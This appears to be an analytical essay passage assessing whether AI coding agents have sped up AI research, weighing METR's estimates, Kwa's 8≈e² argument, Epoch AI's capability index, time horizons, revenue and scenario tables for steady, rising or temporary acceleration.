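Writing code is only part of research, and people write more code when it takes less effort, so the eightfold increase in merged code does not imply an eightfold increase in research output. In a METR note called *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) concludes from this increase that, under standard economic assumptions, AI coding agents alone have more than doubled an individual researcher's total output.

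A simple model of this kind shows how code can grow much faster than research. Let $C$ be the amount of code and $W$ the amount of other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. Research output is

$$R = C^{s}\,W^{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the share of a researcher's time that goes on coding. In this model, the best share stays the same when coding gets easier. If AI makes each hour of coding eight times as productive, researchers therefore write eight times as much code, while $W$ does not change. Output rises by a factor of

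$$8^{s} \approx e^{2s}$$

because 8 is close to $e^2$. A researcher who spends a third of the time coding becomes twice as productive.

The result also depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code does as much as it used to. AI may write longer programs for the same job. If its code were twice as long as necessary, the real increase would be fourfold.

| Share of time spent coding | Researcher's output if useful code rises 8-fold | Researcher's output if useful code rises 4-fold |
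|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 33% | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2 times |

In this model, if useful code rose eightfold, an individual researcher's output more than doubles when coding took more than a third of their time. If useful code rose only fourfold, coding must have taken more than half of their time for output to more than double.

Some of the eightfold increase in code must be for things that researchers previously did not bother to write. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who spent a third of the time coding could become at most 1.5 times as productive, by Amdahl's law, and would need at most 1.5 times as much code. The extra code probably includes tools, charts and tests that used to take more time to write than they were worth. These can be useful, but they are worth less than the code that people wrote even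 when coding took longer.

The quality of AI's code is another reason for caution. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, examined repairs that recent AI agents had made to programs. The programs' maintainers would not accept roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code that it has merged, which excludes some of the worst work, but a company can lower its standards when it has too much code to read.

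Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. He had Claude check the mathematics but did not have another person check it.

Even doubling each researcher's output would raise the pace of progress by a factor of only about 1.6, with $\lambda$ at 0.7. This is close to the factor of 1.67 implied by METR's central estimates, though both calculations are rough enough that the match may be a coincidence. They do show that an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a much smaller rise in the pace of research.

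### Measures from outside the companies

Epoch AI's analysis *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks at four measures of capability and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the time developers introduced reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

That acceleration came too early to be the one METR attributes to AI. A new training method, developed by people, explains it better. AI's effect would appear as a further acceleration after October 2025, but Epoch AI's index shows little sign of one. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly above the trend of about 14 since late 2024.

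METR's finding could still be right. Anthropic could have sped up while the industry did not, especially if it was catching up. The best public score also omits models that companies keep for their own use. But if AI is speeding up research at every leading company, the public frontier should eventually rise faster too, so a year of progress on trend is some evidence that AI has sped up research across the industry by less than twofold.

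METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has been doubling at shorter and shorter intervals, according to figures in the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Models | Dates | Rise in time horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 6 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 4 months |
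| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 to February 2026 | 3 hours to 12 hours | 3 months |

Growth rates estimated from pairs of models are noisy, so this acceleration may be less steady than it looks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon doubled three times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a year or less, which is about as fast as in 2025.

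The measure also breaks down when it would be most useful. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level in spring 2026. Doubling every three months since Claude Opus 4.6 would have brought the horizon to about 96 hours by November, and doubling every six months to about 34, but the current tests cannot be used to distinguish between these rates.

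Revenue is a different test from benchmarks, because customers pay for work that no benchmark covers. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise even if no company's own rate does. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total grew.

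Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. These records do not depend on a company's own scores, and discoveries in algorithms could feed back into AI. The records are less useful for showing when discoveries were made, since people may publish a result long after they find it. They also miss whatever companies keep secret.

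Results on OpenAI's internal research tasks in July 2026 were little better than the average for the year so far. Naam's reading of them suggests slower progress on realistic work. But the tasks measure how well models do research, and people may get better at using the same model as they get used to it.

At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as a measure that laboratories could share and use alongside other evaluations. OpenAI says it has published its own record over time. Unlike a test, perplexity does not run out of difficult questions. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step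 reasoning. OpenAI's values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

### One rise in the rate, or a rate that keeps rising?

If AI has made research twice as fast but has no further effect, progress on the index will continue along a steeper straight line. If each better model speeds up research further, the line will keep getting steeper. The faster progress could also be temporary.

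The table compares these cases, which all start in October 2025 from an old rate of 10 points a year. In the steady case, the rate immediately jumps to 19. In the rising case, it climbs evenly from 10 to 28 over the first year and continues to climb. In the temporary case, it jumps to 19 and falls back to 10 after a year.

| Months since October 2025 | Points gained, steady | Points gained, rising | Points gained, temporary |
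|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 28.5 | 35.3 | 24 |
| 24 | 38 | 56 | 29 |

All three cases give the same total after a year, so they also give the same acceleration of 1.9. The steady and rising cases are never more than about 2 points apart during that year, and with only a handful of models, one unusually good or bad model could hide a gap that small. The cases would be easy to distinguish by the end of the second year.

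There are hints that the rate is still rising. METR says that some growth rates have recently increased, and it thinks AI's contribution has grown. The published estimates also rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 in about six weeks. This is weak evidence, because the estimates cover overlapping periods and METR added models that earlier estimates left out. The total rate could have stayed the same if AI's share grew while the other causes of the late 2025 acceleration faded.

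There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. Companies had been using very little compute for this training, so they could increase the amount quickly, but not once it made up a large part of their total compute. The essay therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. In May 2026, Todd also thought it was too early to call the latest gains an acceleration, because they depended heavily on Claude Mythos, whose strength might come from a one-off rise in training compute. METR's later finding on compute makes that explanation less likely for Anthropic's progress as a whole.

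METR sees no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it has little confidence in this assessment.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's figure of 1.9 cannot support that by itself, since a single average over a year is consistent with every column of the table. He also cites Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's records of how much research Claude leads and projects that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027. Todd's projection is a better basis for a forecast because it follows a trend over time, but an increase in Claude's share of the work does not translate directly into a faster pace.

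Deliberate pauses will make the next measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic decided to delay the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, an acceleration of 1.9 would measure as about 1.7, even though research had become no harder.
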